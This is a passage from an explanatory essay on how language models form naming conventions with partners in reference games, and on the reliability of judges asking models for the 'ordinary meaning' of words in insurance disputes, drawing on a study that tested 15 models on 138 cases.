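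None of the models became more efficient as speakers without special instructions, and three gave longer descriptions as the game went on. They did better as listeners. When the pictures appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually identified every picture from recorded human descriptions. But each picture kept the same label throughout in that version, so a model could have matched descriptions to labels without considering the pictures. When the pictures changed places each time, GPT-4's accuracy went from 88.9% to 91.2%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

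Those models are now old, but experiments from 2026 also found differences between models and people. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), human pairs needed fewer words with each round, while the models didn't use the conversation to work out what their partner needed. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of models did form conventions and were highly accurate, as were pairs of people, but mixed pairs were less accurate and shared fewer words. This was still true after new instructions made the models' descriptions about as short as people's.

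*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) suggests that models can succeed together without adjusting to each other partly because they already use similar wording. It compared the wording that real partners shared with the wording shared by sham pairs, whose members had not played together. Among people, the odds of an overlap were 6.85 times higher for real partners. Among models, they were only 1.26 times higher, and the difference could have been due to chance. The sham pairs of models already overlapped in 95% to 100% of turns, so real partners could hardly overlap more. But a person who calls a picture "the angry goose" when models would call it "the dancer" needs a partner who can adjust.

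Models also differ in how well they keep track of who is speaking. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Pia's incomplete instructions could be filled in from context more reliably than Lisa's. GPT adjusted to the change of speaker much as people did. Gemini treated one speaker as unreliable and then treated the next the same way, while Claude behaved nearly the same way with both.

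Training can improve this kind of adaptation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that models formed conventions significantly better after training on examples from human conversations, even though these didn't include the picture game. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training models on repeated games so that they adapt to a person's earlier turns.

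These experiments mostly test whether a model can learn someone's name for a picture. Learning where someone draws the boundary of a word is harder. Suppose Nora mentions that she counts hot dogs as sandwiches because they have a filling between two sides of bread, and later asks how many sandwiches are on a menu that includes bratwurst in a roll. A model that only remembered her remark about hot dogs would leave out the bratwurst, while one that had learned her concept of a sandwich would count it. The second model would also leave it out if Tom, who uses the word more narrowly, asked the same question.

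Nora might also change her usage to match the model's. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a study in which people's typed messages to models became more like the models' messages in wording and style, at about the rate found between people. If many people talk to models that all favour the same answers, this could reduce the differences among people.

### The ordinary meaning of "landscaping"

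American judges often interpret a contract or law according to its *ordinary meaning*, or how ordinary speakers would understand it. In the 2024 case Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, the parties disputed whether "landscaping" in a contractor's insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning and discussed this use of models in a separate opinion. As Purushothama, Min and colleagues recount in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), he reasoned that models learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people mostly use words. In a later case about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as restraining them, he asked models about the phrase "physically restrained".

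Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful way to find a word's ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. A poll would show a judge how large the majority is. If 95 people said a trampoline was landscaping, the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" would be fairly clear, but if only 52 did, the judge might conclude that the word has no single ordinary meaning here. A model that just answers "yes" doesn't distinguish these cases.

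Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a car's satnav is an "accessory". Other researchers had already collected answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama's team asked the models each question in nine ways, such as by reversing "yes or no", adding "not", or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. They then checked whether each model's answers changed, and whether the probability it gave to "covered" rose with the share of people who answered "covered".

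At least one wording changed the answer in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six models each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 was steadier than these figures suggest, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether they disagree that someone is *not* covered. But a lawyer could try different wordings until one produced a convenient answer.

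GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". They predicted the majority's answer in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered".

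GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong about people. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer "covered", but only 17% of people did.

Other tests found similar problems with wording. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that various models' answers changed considerably. Waldon and colleagues used two questions to show how easily small edits could change a model's answer. Supporters of the method, such as Hoffman and Arbel, think models can still give courts a cheap and reliable view of ordinary usage.

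These results don't tell us how today's strongest models would do. Apart from GPT-4, the 15 models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the researchers chose ones with little training beyond text prediction and instruction tuning. Newer models probably handle negation better. But a model could give the same answer to all nine wordings even when people are evenly split on the answer, and Parikh's results suggest that current models often agree with one another where people don't. A judge who wants to know how many people would consider a trampoline landscaping can learn more from a survey than from a model, even if the survey has only 30 people.
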